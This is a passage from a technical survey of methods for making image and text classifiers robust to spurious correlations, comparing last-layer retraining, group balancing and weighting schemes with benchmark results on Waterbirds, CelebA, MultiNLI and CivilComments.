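The balancing method also mattered. With held-out data, upsampling gave 89.2% on Waterbirds and 67.7% on CelebA, while DFR, which subsamples, gave 92.9% and 88.3%. Kirichenko and colleagues conclude that subsampling is important, but the versions with upsampling also lacked the L1 penalty and the averaging. On Waterbirds, the penalty alone has a larger effect than the whole difference. On CelebA, each has a far smaller effect than the 20-point difference, so the conclusion seems right there.

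In 2019, Kang and colleagues proposed refitting the last layer on training data balanced only by class, for datasets with rare classes. This gave 74.5% on Waterbirds and 52.9% on CelebA, little or no better than ordinary training. Another of their methods, which only rescales each class's score, did worst in the comparison, at about 40% and 36%.

### Whether robust training produces better features

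If ordinary training already learns the core features, methods like Group DRO may also succeed because of how they train the last layer. *On Feature Learning in the Presence of Spurious Correlations* (Izmailov, Kirichenko and colleagues, 2022) tested this by applying DFR to networks trained in different ways. If Group DRO trained the encoder to represent the core feature better, its advantage should remain after every network gets a new last layer.

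They added two datasets whose images look very different from ImageNet's. FMOW contains satellite images of 62 kinds of land use, grouped by world region. CXR-14 contains chest X-rays for detecting a collapsed lung, and the cue is the drain doctors insert to treat it. The table shows worst-group accuracy before and after refitting, with Group DRO stopped at its best point.

| Dataset | Ordinary training | Group DRO |
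|---|---|---|
| Waterbirds | 68.9% → 91.1% | 90.7% → 89.9% |
| CelebA | 44.0% → 89.4% | 90.6% → 91.1% |
| FMOW | 31.4% → 41.6% | 33.1% → 42.5% |
| MultiNLI | 67.5% → 72.6% | 73.5% → 73.3% |
| CivilComments | 61.0% → 78.8% | 80.4% → 77.3% |

(The CivilComments figures are higher than before because Izmailov and colleagues merged the eight demographic categories into one.)

Group DRO was ahead by up to 47 points before refitting, but afterwards the two were within 2 points of each other on every dataset. Refitting also barely improved the best Group DRO networks, except on FMOW, where the validation images are as recent as the test images and the training images are older. Izmailov and colleagues conclude that Group DRO mostly helps the network weight its features better, rather than learn better features.

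DFR gives only a lower bound on how well a last layer could do with a given representation. On CivilComments, it lowered Group DRO's result from 80.4% to 77.3%, so the network's original last layer was better than the one DFR found. Izmailov and colleagues acknowledge that DFR may not find the best one. Even if we take the better figure for each network, Group DRO leads by at most 2 points on four of the datasets and is slightly behind on Waterbirds.

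In the same experiment, reweighting lost much of its effect when training continued for too long, but most of the damage was in the last layer. On CelebA, Izmailov and colleagues trained a network with the groups balanced, and its worst-group accuracy was 83.7% with early stopping and 49.1% without. Refitting the last layer raised these to 89.8% and 85.4%. It also raised group DRO without early stopping from 66.3% to 90.4%. Similarly, on the image benchmarks, strong penalties on large weights tended to raise worst-group accuracy before refitting without improving the features. On CelebA, the network trained without any such penalty was the worst before refitting and the best after.

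Some datasets can't be fully balanced because they lack examples of certain combinations. CXR-14, for instance, has no known healthy patients with a chest drain. Izmailov and colleagues instead refitted the last layer on the entire validation set, and the worst-group AUC rose only from 68.8% to 71.6%.

### How much the encoder learns from the biased data

The choice of starting network did affect the features. Across 78 networks on each of Waterbirds and CelebA, and 40 on FMOW, worst-group accuracy after DFR rose roughly linearly with accuracy on data like the training data, so the more accurate networks had better core features.

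Some of those features came from pretraining. Izmailov and colleagues froze a ResNet-50 trained only on ImageNet and fitted a last layer on balanced Waterbirds images. It reached 88.2%, compared with 92.9% when they first trained the encoder on Waterbirds. With a larger, more modern network, training the encoder on Waterbirds raised the result from 94.0% to 94.3%. They advise against using Waterbirds as the main measure of feature learning, although most papers on the subject report it first.

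When Kirichenko and colleagues trained a network on Waterbirds from random weights, its worst-group accuracy was 6.9%, and DFR raised it only to 53.9%. The training set of 4,795 images is probably too small for a network to learn about birds from scratch. On CelebA, which has over 160,000 training images, DFR reached 85.0% worst-group accuracy without pretraining.

MultiNLI is a much better test of what training on biased data can teach. With a BERT encoder that had not been trained on the task, refitting the last layer gave a worst-group accuracy of 37.4%, close to the 33.3% expected from guessing among the three answers. With an encoder trained on MultiNLI in the ordinary way, it gave 73.8%. The encoder clearly learned to compare sentences, even though negation words were a cue in its training data. It also learned more about the cue while learning this core feature. Worst-group accuracy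 for predicting whether a sentence contained a negation word rose from 69.9% to 83.6%.

### The same finding for unfamiliar domains

Rosenfeld, Ravikumar and Risteski (2022) independently reached a similar conclusion in *Domain-Adjusted Regression* for a different problem, domain generalisation. Here a network trains on images from several sources, such as photographs, paintings and cartoons, and then classifies images from a source it has never seen. There may be no single known cue, and no minority examples to balance.

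Researchers trained a ResNet-50 on all but one source, froze it, and fitted a new last layer on images from every source, including the one left out. They call this "cheating" because the difficulty of the problem is having no data from the new source. They did not use the test images to fit the new layer. Accuracy was about 10 to 15 percentage points higher than with the best existing methods. It was usually close to that of a network trained in full on all the sources, though about 5 points lower on a few sources.

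Rosenfeld and colleagues considered whether refitting the last layer worked only because a linear classifier can fit anything when the representation has enough dimensions. If so, refitting should have worked equally well on a network that had only been pretrained. It worked less well, so the useful features came from ordinary training on the other sources.

They then tried to fit the last layer without cheating. Their method whitens the representation separately for each training source, so that the sources look alike, and fits one classifier for all of them under the constraint that each source's average image gets equal probability for every class. For a new source, it uses the average of the training sources' adjustments. On Office-Home, a collection of everyday objects in four styles, this beat ordinary training by about 3 points on each style, but on one source of another collection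 it was nearly 4 points worse. These gains are much smaller than those from cheating, so even though good weights exist, they are still hard to find without the right data.

### Background and texture in ImageNet networks

Each benchmark has one labelled cue. Kirichenko and colleagues also tried DFR on networks trained on ImageNet, where nobody planned the shortcuts.

To study reliance on backgrounds, they used ImageNet-9, which groups some of ImageNet's images into nine broad classes and has a version that puts each object on a random background. Refitting the last layer on the random-background version improved accuracy on such images, on objects against black backgrounds, and on objects pasted onto paintings. Adding the original images to the refitting data mostly preserved accuracy on them.

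They also measured reliance on the background directly, which worst-group accuracy does not do. They replaced the background of each test image in seven ways and counted how often the network's answer stayed the same. It stayed the same for 87.5% of images when the last layer was fitted on the original images and for 92.4% when it was fitted on images with random backgrounds. On test images with random backgrounds, the network named the background's class instead of the object's less often, with the rate falling from 14.8% to 11.2%. DFR reduced reliance on the background, but about three quarters of these errors remained.

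Refitting the last layer was less effective at reducing reliance on texture. Kirichenko and colleagues refitted the last layer of an ordinary ImageNet network on stylised images, which keep the shapes of objects but replace their textures. They then compared its shape bias with that of networks trained in full on the same images. Shape bias is the share of answers that match an object's shape when its shape and texture suggest different classes.

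| Network (all ResNet-50) | Shape bias | Accuracy on ImageNet |
|---|---|---|
| Trained on ImageNet | 21.4% | 76.0% |
| Last layer refitted on stylised images | 34.0% | 65.1% |
| Last layer refitted on both | 30.6% | 74.5% |
| Trained in full on both | 34.7% | 74.6% |
| Trained in full on stylised images | 81.4% | 60.3% |

When the data included both kinds of image, refitting the last layer did nearly as well as full training and used a tiny fraction of the compute. With stylised images alone, refitting closed only about a fifth of the gap from 21.4% to 81.4%.

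Kirichenko and colleagues suspect that shape bias depends largely on the last layer. They cite a network that was trained on both kinds of image and then again on ImageNet. It was more accurate than the ordinary network on every test they tried and seemed to have learned more about shape, but its shape bias was 20.5%. That network may well have had shape features that its last layer gave little weight. But the last layer's data can't explain the gap between 34.0% and 81.4%, because both networks used the same stylised images. The gap exists because the ordinary network's encoder had not learned shape in a form that a retrained last layer could use.

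## How much balance and weight the last layer needs

DFR replaces the last layer and fits the new one on balanced data that the encoder has not seen. Researchers can test which change produces the gain by refitting the layer on held-out data that is as skewed as the training set.

LaBonte, Muthukumar and Kumar (2023) tried this in *Towards Last-layer Retraining for Group Robustness with Fewer Annotations*. They split each training set at random, trained a network on the larger part, and refitted its last layer on the rest, which needs to be only 5% of the data. In both stages they sampled the classes equally often but ignored the groups, so each class kept its skewed mix of groups. The table gives worst-group accuracy.

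| Dataset | Whole network trained on all the training data | Last layer refitted on the same data | Last layer refitted on a held-out part |
|---|---|---|---|
| Waterbirds | 72.6% | 71.0% | 77.4% |
| CelebA | 66.3% | 66.9% | 73.0% |
| CivilComments | 60.2% | 61.9% | 77.9% |
| MultiNLI | 67.4% | 67.0% | 63.0% |

Holding data back helped on three datasets, by almost 18 points on CivilComments, even though the encoder had less data to learn from. The last column overstates the gains a little because it shows the best of four splits. LaBonte and colleagues called the result a "free lunch" and did not determine its cause. Refitting the last layer on examples the network had already seen changed almost nothing, which is consistent with Kirichenko and colleagues' view that the encoder has learned accidental details of those examples.

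Other experiments in the same paper suggested that balance mattered more than refitting. When the researchers refitted the last layer on half of the validation set without balancing classes or groups, worst-group accuracy was 41.9% on CelebA, 57.6% on CivilComments and 64.6% on MultiNLI. Ordinary training on the same data did at least as well (44.5%, 59.1% and 69.1%). Sampling the classes equally raised the refitted layer's accuracy to 73.7% on CelebA and 80.4% on CivilComments, but made no difference on MultiNLI, where the classes are already equally common. Sampling the groups equally gave 87.0% on CelebA, 81.8% on CivilComments and 70.8% on MultiNLI.

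They also varied the number of worst-group examples in a refitting set of fixed size. On CelebA, for instance, they changed the set from 92 images in every group to 23 blond men and 161 blond women, with the other two groups unchanged. Averaged over the four datasets, a quarter of the worst-group examples gave 67% of the full improvement over ordinary training. Some of that improvement comes from balancing the classes, which stayed equal in size throughout, so the 67% overstates the benefit of partial group balance.

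### A hypothesis about margins

Hill and colleagues, including two of the three authors from 2023, tried to explain the free lunch. Their three-step argument started from neural collapse, the tendency for the representations of all the training examples in a class to shrink towards the class average if training goes on long enough.

1. Majority groups dominate the class averages, so a last layer trained on collapsed representations learns to rely on the cue.
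2. The encoder has not trained on the held-out examples, so their representations stay spread out.
3. Gradient descent on these representations tends towards the max-margin classifier, which in some settings has the best possible worst-group accuracy.

For two classes, their measure of collapse reduces to $2\sigma^2/D^2$, where $D$ is the distance between the class averages and $\sigma^2$ is the variance within classes along the line that joins them. It should fall to zero under neural collapse, but on all four datasets it dropped in the first few passes through the data and then stayed roughly constant, even when they trained more than three times as long as usual. Its values on training and held-out data were within a factor of ten of each other.

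The test used 100,352 numbers per image from the ResNet-50, which is the size of its output before pooling. The last layer normally receives only 2,048 averages of those numbers, and these averages could have collapsed further than the measure suggests.

The evidence also didn't support the step about margins. If large margins protected a group, each group's smallest margin on the held-out data should have predicted its test accuracy. The correlations were below 0.3 for every group on Waterbirds, close to zero on CivilComments, and never above 0.53 on any dataset. The refitted layers had also not reached the max-margin classifier after ten times the usual number of steps at a tenth of the usual step size, which is about the normal amount of training. If an ordinary refit stops well short of the max-margin classifier, that classifier can hardly explain why refitting works.

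### Varying the balance in both stages

Hill and colleagues then controlled the balance directly by setting the ratio of minority to majority examples within each class to 0.05, 0.1, 0.2, 0.5 or 1, separately for training and refitting. They kept the classes equal in size and the amount of data in each stage constant. For comparison, they trained ordinary networks on as much data as the two stages used together.

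Refitting the last layer clearly beat ordinary training only when the held-out set was better balanced than the training set, and it did harm when the held-out set was worse balanced. Its worst-group accuracy was close to that of a network trained entirely on data with the held-out set's ratio. Balancing the small held-out set therefore worked about as well as balancing all the data.

The correlation between the two methods' worst-group accuracy, averaged over the five ratios, was 0.93 on Waterbirds and above 0.99 on CivilComments, but 0.74 on CelebA and 0.80 on MultiNLI. One of the five CelebA coefficients was only 0.35. A high correlation shows that the two accuracies rise and fall together but not that they are equal, so the direct comparison at matching ratios is better evidence. Swin-Tiny, an image network with a different architecture, gave the same pattern on Waterbirds and CelebA.

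MultiNLI was an exception in another way, because its worst-group accuracy fell as the ratio approached 1. Hill and colleagues cite 2025 work by Qiao and colleagues, who found that the best mix for this dataset has more majority than minority examples. Groups can differ in difficulty as well as size, so making them equal in size may not maximize worst-group accuracy.

These results explain most of the free lunch from refitting the last layer. In 2023, the researchers had trained the whole network by upsampling the smaller class, which makes worst-group accuracy collapse on CelebA and CivilComments. The collapse does not carry over to a new last layer, so refitting repaired damage caused by the balancing method. When Hill and colleagues refitted on equally skewed data without balancing the classes, worst-group accuracy on all four datasets was no better than with ordinary training. With class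 balancing, refitting could bring a badly balanced network up to about the level of the best balanced one.

The explanation is less complete for Waterbirds. Hill and colleagues point out that the strong result there came from refitting on the validation set, which is better balanced than the training set. But the 77.4% in the table above came from a split of the training set alone. Upsampling had not damaged the baseline in that case, since a network trained without class balancing scored 72.4%. Choosing the best of four splits may account for part of the 5-point gain.

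Hill and colleagues also found three combinations of balancing methods, one on CelebA and two on CivilComments, in which refitting beat every ordinarily trained network by at least one standard deviation. They suggest the particular examples in the held-out set may matter. With 64 combinations and three runs of each, a few such results could also be due to chance.

### Why the training set's balance can drop out

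A linear model gives a simple reason for the main result. Zheng, Ye and Zhang (2025), in *NeuronTune*, treat the label as a number $y = m + \varepsilon$, where $m$ is the part that the core features determine and $\varepsilon$ is noise. The cue equals $y$ plus some noise of its own in a share $p$ of the examples, and $-y$ plus noise in the rest. With plenty of data, least squares gives the cue and the core signal the weights

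$$u_{\text{cue}} = \frac{(2p-1)\,\eta_c^2}{\eta_c^2 + \eta_s^2 + 4p(1-p)\,v}, \qquad u_{\text{core}} = 1 - (2p-1)\,u_{\text{cue}},$$

where $v$, $\eta_c^2$ and $\eta_s^2$ are the variances of $m$, of $\varepsilon$ and of the cue's noise. The published formula for the cue omits the term with $v$, because Zheng and colleagues minimise a lower bound on the loss. It is exact only when $p$ is one half or 1.

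If the encoder preserves both signals, refitting the last layer means solving the same problem on new data. The formula then holds with $p$ measured in the refitting set, and the training set's $p$ has no effect. With $v = \eta_c^2 = 1$ and $\eta_s^2 = 0.1$, the cue's weight falls from 0.71 at a minority-to-majority ratio of 0.05 to 0.40 at 0.2, 0.17 at 0.5 and zero at 1, while the core signal's weight rises from 0.36 to 1. At a ratio of 0.5, the cue has already lost about three quarters of the weight it had at 0.05. The formula doesn't account for a small refitting set or an encoder that loses part of the core signal, both of which can occur in practice.

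### How heavy the weights should be

The researchers in these ratio experiments set the balance by discarding examples. Weighting the examples instead would keep all of them, and the weights' effect lasts if the last layer has too few features to separate its data.

*Thumb on the Scale* gives a precise theory of this case for two classes of unequal size. The key quantity is $\delta = d/n$, the number of features $d$ divided by the number of refitting examples $n$. The minority class makes up a share $\pi_+$ of the data and the majority class a share $\pi_-$. Each representation is the centre of its class, $+\mu$ or $-\mu$, plus independent standard normal noise in every entry, and the signal strength $s$ is the length of $\mu$. The last layer minimises the squared loss, with weight $\rho$ on each minority example and 1 on each majority example. When $d$ and $n$ are both large, the two classes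 have the same error rate if

$$\rho = \frac{\pi_-}{\pi_+} + \left(\frac{\pi_-}{\pi_+} - 1\right)\frac{\delta}{2\pi_+ - \delta}.$$

The usual choice is $\pi_-/\pi_+$, which makes the classes count equally, and the rest is a correction for scarce data. The formula simplifies to

$$\rho = \frac{2\pi_- - \delta}{2\pi_+ - \delta} = \frac{n_- - d/2}{n_+ - d/2},$$

where $n_-$ and $n_+$ are the class sizes. The weight is thus the ratio of the class sizes after subtracting half the number of features from each. The subtraction takes away a larger fraction of the smaller class, so that class needs more weight than its size alone would suggest.

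Suppose there are 1,000 examples, 200 of them in the minority, with 200 features and a signal strength of 2. Then $\delta = 0.2$ and the weight is $(800-100)/(200-100) = 7$, not the usual 4. The error rate of both classes is

$$Q\!\left(\frac{s^2\sqrt{1-\Delta}}{\sqrt{\Delta + s^2}}\right), \qquad \Delta = \frac{\delta}{4\pi_+} + \frac{\delta}{4\pi_-},$$

where $Q(t)$ is the probability that a standard normal variable exceeds $t$. Here $\Delta$ is 0.3125, so the error is $Q(1.60)$, or about 5.5%. Subsampling would leave 200 examples in each class, which raises both $\delta$ and $\Delta$ to 0.5 and the error to $Q(1.33)$, or 9.1%.

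The equations also give the error for other weights and other numbers of features. The table shows the error of whichever class does worse.

| Method | 200 features ($\delta = 0.2$) | 350 features ($\delta = 0.35$) |
|---|---|---|
| No weighting | 9.4% | 12.3% |
| Usual weight (4) | 5.6% | 9.1% |
| Equal-error weight (7 or 25) | 5.5% | 10.3% |
| Subsampling | 9.1% | 26.1% |

With 200 features, the usual weight gives nearly all the improvement, and raising it from 4 to 7 gains only about a tenth of a point. The paper calls this a strong improvement, which seems too generous. With 350 features, the equal-error weight is 25 and does worse than the usual one. A weight this large makes the fit depend heavily on noise in the minority examples, which raises the error on both classes.

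The proof that the equal-error weight is optimal assumes that increasing a class's weight always lowers that class's error, which is false in this example, though an appendix notes that the weight can overcorrect when the classes are far apart.

The formula applies only if $\delta < 2\pi_+$, so the minority class must have more than half as many examples as there are features. The weight grows without limit as $\delta$ approaches $2\pi_+$. Beyond that point, the minority class has the higher error at every weight.

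### Tests on real images

To test the theory, the researchers refitted the last layer of a fine-tuned ResNet-34 on small samples of images. Using the raw number of features as $d$ would have made $\delta$ far too high. Because a few directions accounted for almost all the variance, they set $d$ to the number needed to capture 99% of it, which was 3 for telling straight hair from other hair on CelebA and 2 for telling airplanes from trucks.

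With 20 refitting examples, the formula gives straight hair, which appears in 21% of the images, a weight of 5.3 instead of the usual 3.8. It gives airplanes, which make up 9% of their dataset, a weight of 21.5 instead of 10.1. Both of the formula's weights gave more even results than the usual ones, though a sample of 20 contains only one or two airplanes. With 1,000 CelebA images, the formula's weight is nearly the same as the usual one, and neither was quite the best.

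The researchers also tested deer against horses, with 9 effective features, 20 examples and a 17% minority. This gives $\delta = 0.45$, above the limit of 0.34. As predicted, the two error rates did not meet at any weight up to 60.

None of these tasks has a known spurious feature, and the model has none. With two mirror-image classes, unequal class sizes push the decision threshold towards the minority class. Unequal group sizes also change how much the classifier relies on the spurious feature. *Thumb on the Scale* therefore does not provide a weight for waterbirds on land, although its framework allows group weights.

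The effect of weights also depends on the loss. With the squared loss, weights affect the classifier unless it can match every label exactly, which generally requires about as many features as examples. Under the more common logistic loss, they eventually stop having an effect once the classes are separable, which can happen with far fewer features. Even points with random labels are usually separable when there are fewer than two points per feature.

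### Where DFR falls

Counting every feature, DFR on Waterbirds is far outside the range of this theory. Its balanced subset has 532 images and the representation has 2,048 features, so $\delta$ is about 3.8. During tuning, when DFR fits on half the validation set, $\delta$ is about 7.7. A linear classifier can separate so few images, so weighting the examples would have no lasting effect without a penalty. DFR subsamples instead of weighting, and its L1 penalty leaves far fewer than 2,048 features in use.

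Counting only the directions with high variance could reverse the conclusion. If ten directions were enough for Waterbirds, $\delta$ would be about 0.02. But Holstege and colleagues' whitening experiments suggest that directions with low variance, which this count would leave out, contain useful information about the birds. The effective value of $\delta$ is uncertain and depends on the penalty and the length of training as well as on the data.

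Weighting and subsampling can be compared directly on the benchmarks. LaBonte and colleagues refitted last layers on half of each validation set, with a squared penalty on the layer's weights. They balanced the groups either by subsampling or by sampling each group equally often, which is, on average, equivalent to weighting.

| Dataset | Features per held-out example ($\delta$) | Smallest group | Worst-group accuracy, equal sampling | Worst-group accuracy, subsampling |
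|---|---|---|---|---|
| Waterbirds | 3.4 | about 66 | 92.4% | 91.6% |
| CelebA | 0.21 | about 91 | 87.0% | 88.1% |
| CivilComments | 0.03 | about 1,055 | 81.8% | 79.2% |
| MultiNLI | 0.02 | about 306 | 70.8% | 68.3% |

Keeping all the data was about 2.5 points better on the two text datasets, where examples greatly outnumber features. On the image datasets, the methods were within about a point of each other. This pattern fits the theory, but the results varied by 1 or 2 points between runs, so the evidence is modest.

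The total number of examples can be misleading. CelebA has almost five held-out images per feature, but only about 91 of those images show blond men. A penalty seems to matter a great deal when a group is this small. Hill and colleagues used no penalty and found subsampling consistently better than upsampling or weighting on CelebA. Kirichenko and colleagues' upsampled version also had no penalty, and it did much worse than DFR on that dataset. When the smallest group is tiny compared with the number of features, subsampling is the safer choice, even though it discards data.

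## Finding the weights without group labels

DFR needs only a few hundred balanced examples, but someone has to know what the spurious feature is and record its value for each candidate example. Several methods try to avoid this labeling by inferring which examples break the correlation. For most of them, the starting point is that a network that relies on the background tends to misclassify birds on unusual backgrounds, so its mistakes help identify the minority groups.

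### Upweighting a first network's mistakes

Liu, Haghgoo and colleagues (2021), in *Just Train Twice*, built a method called JTT on this observation. It trains the whole network twice:

1. Train a network in the ordinary way, but stop after $T$ steps.
2. Collect the error set $E$, which contains every training example that this network gets wrong.
3. Train a second network to minimise

$$\lambda_{\text{up}} \sum_{i \in E} \ell_i + \sum_{i \notin E} \ell_i ,$$

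where $\ell_i$ is the loss on example $i$ and $\lambda_{\text{up}}$ sets how much the first network's mistakes count.

Suppose the first network classifies the Waterbirds training images by background alone. Its error set is then exactly the 240 minority images. With $\lambda_{\text{up}} = 19$, the 184 landbirds on water count as 3,496 images, close to the 3,498 landbirds on land, and the 56 waterbirds on land count as 1,064, close to the 1,057 waterbirds on water. The background then no longer predicts the label, and the reweighting required no background labels. Real error sets match the minority groups less exactly, because a real network also misclassifies some majority images and classifies some minority images correctly.

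JTT raised worst-group accuracy by an average of 16.2 points over ordinary training on Waterbirds, CelebA, MultiNLI and CivilComments. This closed 75% of the gap between ordinary training and Group DRO, which needs a group label for every training example. Average accuracy fell by 4.2 points.

JTT also did better than two related methods. Learning from Failure trains both networks at the same time, pushes the first towards easy examples, and weights each example by $\ell_B/(\ell_B + \ell_D)$, where $\ell_B$ is the first network's loss and $\ell_D$ the second's. The other minimises the average loss over the fraction of examples with the highest current loss, so the upweighted set changes during training.

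### Using examples the network has not seen

JTT has to stop its first network early because it looks for mistakes on the training set. Qiu, Potapczynski and colleagues (2023), in *Simple and Fast Group Robustness by Automatic Feature Reweighting*, look for them on held-out examples instead. Even a network that fits its whole training set does worse on new minority examples than on new majority ones. Their method, AFR, works as follows:

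1. Split the training set at random, and train a network in the ordinary way on 80% of it until it converges.
2. For each example $i$ in the other 20%, compute $\hat p_i$, the probability that the network gives to the correct class, and assign the weight

$$\mu_i = \frac{\beta_{y_i}\, e^{-\gamma \hat p_i}}{\sum_j \beta_{y_j}\, e^{-\gamma \hat p_j}} .$$

3. Refit the last layer on that 20% by minimising $\sum_i \mu_i \ell_i + \lambda \|\phi - \hat\phi\|^2$, where $\hat\phi$ holds the last layer's original weights and $\phi$ the new ones.

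The factor $\beta_y$ is one divided by the number of held-out examples in class $y$, so every class has the same total weight when $\gamma = 0$. A larger $\gamma$ moves weight towards examples the network gets wrong. At $\gamma = 4.4$, an example the network gets wrong with certainty counts $e^{4.4} \approx 81$ times as much as one in the same class that it gets right with certainty.

In Waterbirds, the minority groups make up about 5% of each class, so balancing the classes alone would give the two groups about 5% of the total weight combined. Qiu and colleagues found that at $\gamma = 4.4$, the minority groups had 15% and 31% of the weight and the majority groups had 23% and 31%.

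The penalty $\lambda \|\phi - \hat\phi\|^2$ is meant to protect accuracy on the majority groups and limit overfitting. It probably also keeps the example weights from eventually losing their effect on the result, which would happen without a penalty because a linear classifier can separate the data (a fifth of the Waterbirds training set is 959 images, with 2,048 features each).

SELF, a method by LaBonte and colleagues, also refits the last layer on selected held-out examples. Two of its variants select the examples on which two sets of predictions differ most. One compares the trained network's predictions with those of an earlier, partly trained version, and the other compares them with the same network's predictions when dropout switches off random units. Neither comparison uses labels, so in principle only the selected examples need them.

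SELF generally did better as the selected set grew, except on MultiNLI. It also kept more of its performance than DFR when there were very few group labels. SELF used those labels only to choose its settings, while DFR had to fit the last layer on them.

### Balancing groups that nobody has named

According to Hill and colleagues, AFR and class-balanced refitting work mainly through implicit group-balancing, which brings the groups closer to equal weight without identifying them. This follows from their finding that refitting helps when the held-out data is better balanced than the training data. AFR's weights on Waterbirds fit this explanation well, raising the minority groups' share from about 5% to 46%. With $\gamma = 0$, AFR becomes class-balanced refitting, which Hill and colleagues showed can repair damage from a badly balanced first stage.

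Class balancing alone changes the groups' shares much less. About 6% of the blond people in CelebA are men, so blond men get 3% of the weight when the two classes count equally. That is up from under 1%, but they would get 25% if the four groups counted equally. Still, when LaBonte and colleagues refitted the last layer on CelebA, sampling the classes equally raised worst-group accuracy by over 30 points. Much of that gain probably came from correcting the model's general tendency to answer "not blond", which hurts blond men most, rather than from reducing its reliance on gender.

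Hill and colleagues expect DFR to be roughly the upper limit for any method that refits the last layer without group labels. MultiNLI may be an exception, because equal groups are not the best mix there. For this they cite 2025 work by Qiao and colleagues, which chooses sample weights with influence functions. These estimate how much a loss would change if one training example counted slightly more, so the weights can produce whatever mix helps the worst group most. But the method has to measure the worst group's loss, which normally requires a few group labels.

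### Looking for the cue in the representation

In *ShortcutProbe* (2025), Zheng, Ye and Zhang search for the cue itself. They use held-out examples that the network assigns to the same class, some correctly and some incorrectly. If the network gives a waterbird and a landbird the same label, a shared feature other than the kind of bird may be responsible.

They then learn a few directions, the columns of a matrix $A$, and project each representation $z$ onto them:

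$$s = A(A^\top A)^{-1}A^\top z .$$

Training adjusts $A$ until the last layer makes the same prediction from $s$ alone as it made from $z$, while a penalty keeps $s$ close to $z$. Finally, they refit the last layer so that its loss is low on the full representations and high on the projections. Their other 2025 method, NeuronTune, is a coarser version that discards whole entries of the representation.

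Zheng and colleagues compared ShortcutProbe with earlier methods and used no group labels, even to choose the settings. Every method except ordinary training could use half of the validation set for fitting. The table gives worst-group accuracy. CheXpert is a set of chest X-rays whose groups combine diagnosis with race and gender.

| Method | Waterbirds | CelebA | CheXpert | MultiNLI | CivilComments |
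|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary training | 80.3% | 45.6% | 22.0% | 67.0% | 58.5% |
| JTT | 86.7% | 40.6% | 60.4% | 71.6% | 68.3% |
| DFR with class labels instead of group labels | 90.3% | 72.2% | 72.7% | 72.6% | 76.6% |
| AFR | 88.7% | 77.8% | 72.4% | 66.6% | 74.6% |
| ShortcutProbe | 90.8% | 83.4% | 75.0% | 74.3% | 79.9% |

ShortcutProbe did best on all five datasets, though its lead on Waterbirds was well within the variation between runs. On CelebA, it was about 5 points below the 88.3% that Kirichenko and colleagues reached with group labels. Some of its gain may not depend on finding the cue, because on CheXpert the method also helped when the directions in $A$ were random.

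The Waterbirds column is weak evidence on whether methods can work without group labels. In the validation set, each kind of bird is split evenly between the backgrounds, so balancing the classes also balances the groups almost exactly. Every method that used this set for fitting therefore benefited from the designers' knowledge of the groups.

### Separating an unusual background from a hard bird

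A network can have a high loss on a bird image because the background is unusual or because the bird is hard to identify. Fazla and Hashemi (2026), in *Mitigating Spurious Correlations with Memorization-Guided Dataset De-Biasing*, give each example a separate score for each reason. Both scores are averages of the example's loss over training, a substitute that takes less compute than measuring how far a network has to memorise the example.

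The first score comes from a network deliberately trained to learn the cue. After each pass, the researchers give more weight to the examples with the lowest loss, which tend to follow the correlation. The second score comes from another network, trained with the logarithm of the first network's probabilities added to its own output. This second network has little to learn from examples the first already gets right, so it mostly learns what the cue can't explain.

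They then keep only a tenth of the training set. They start with examples that have a high first score and fill the remaining places with majority examples, spread across easy and hard values of the second score. They train an ordinary network entirely on this subset, with the classes balanced. The table compares this subset with others of the same size. In the coloured digits, the cue matches the label 99.5% of the time. MetaShift and UrbanCars-B are also image datasets with known cues.

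| Training images | Waterbirds | Coloured digits | MetaShift | UrbanCars-B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All | 81.2% | 56.6% | 73.2% | 66.0% |
| Random 10% | 62.2% | 1.8% | 66.0% | 51.1% |
| 10% with the highest error early in training | 88.1% | 52.7% | 35.2% | 28.5% |
| Random 10%, balanced using group labels | 92.7% | 71.7% | 70.1% | 84.0% |
| 10% chosen by the two scores | 91.9% | 83.4% | 79.4% | 84.3% |

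Implicit balancing could explain the Waterbirds result. The training set has 240 images from the minority groups, and a tenth of the set is 479 images, so a subset of that size that included all 240 would be half minority examples. The subset's success on MetaShift is harder to explain this way, because it beat the group-balanced subset by 9 points, although results varied by 2 or 3 points between runs.

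### Turning shortcuts into rules

Ravuru and Srivastava (2026), in *UNMASK*, define the groups for text classifiers by explicit rules, and use the classifier's errors only to help choose the rules:

1. A language model reads training examples without their labels and proposes surface patterns, each written as a line of code that checks whether a text contains the pattern.
2. A statistical test keeps the patterns that are correlated with a label in two separate parts of the data.
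3. A second test looks at texts that contain a pattern but don't have the associated label. It drops the pattern unless the classifier predicts that label for these texts more often than for texts without the pattern.
4. A language model rewrites some of the texts to remove a pattern while preserving the meaning. The pattern stays on the list only if this lowers the classifier's probability for the associated label.
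5. The code sorts the training examples by label and by whether they contain each pattern. The researchers subsample the resulting groups to equal size and refit the last layer on them.

On CivilComments, this raised the worst-group accuracy of BERT from 59.0% to 71.8%. Kirichenko and colleagues reached 70.1% with hand-labelled groups. The two results appear about equal, because the difference is smaller than the variation between runs and the 70.1% comes from the earlier paper.

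The patterns covered all eight demographic identities that define the benchmark's groups except "male" and "female". A simpler search for single words associated with a label found only insults, and refitting with those words gave 64.8%. In sentiment classifiers, none of the 13 patterns that the researchers could test by rewriting influenced the answer, even though all had passed the statistical test. These were sentiment words, which are part of the task itself.

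The method can only find shortcuts that fit in a line of code, which excludes things like topic and style. It also lets a language model decide which patterns are irrelevant to the task. A person who labels groups by hand makes the same decision explicitly, by naming the cue.

### Where the guess breaks

JTT upweights the examples that a first network misclassifies, so it can't help if that network makes no mistakes. Ravuru and Srivastava left JTT out of their CivilComments tests because BERT misclassified only about 3% of the examples, too few for the upweighting to work. JTT needs a first network that has learned the cue but not yet memorised the exceptions. If the network trains too briefly, it misclassifies almost every example. Held-out data makes the timing less critical. When Zheng and colleagues looked for shortcuts using Waterbirds training images instead of held-out ones, worst-group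 accuracy hardly improved, because the network already classified most of those images correctly.

Li, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Let Samples Speak*, worked out exactly when a related guess succeeds. They treat an example as a minority example if its representation is closer to the average of another class than to the average of its own. Their analysis uses the same kind of data as the 300-number task that Puli and colleagues studied, in which the core feature has size 1, the cue has size $B$, and the cue matches the label in a share $\rho$ of the examples. The class averages are then

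$$\pm\big((2\rho - 1)B,\; 1,\; 0, \dots, 0\big).$$

A minority example with label $+1$ is at $(-B, 1)$ plus noise. Its dot product with its own class average is $1 - (2\rho-1)B^2$, so it lies closer to the wrong class if

$$(2\rho - 1)B^2 > 1 .$$

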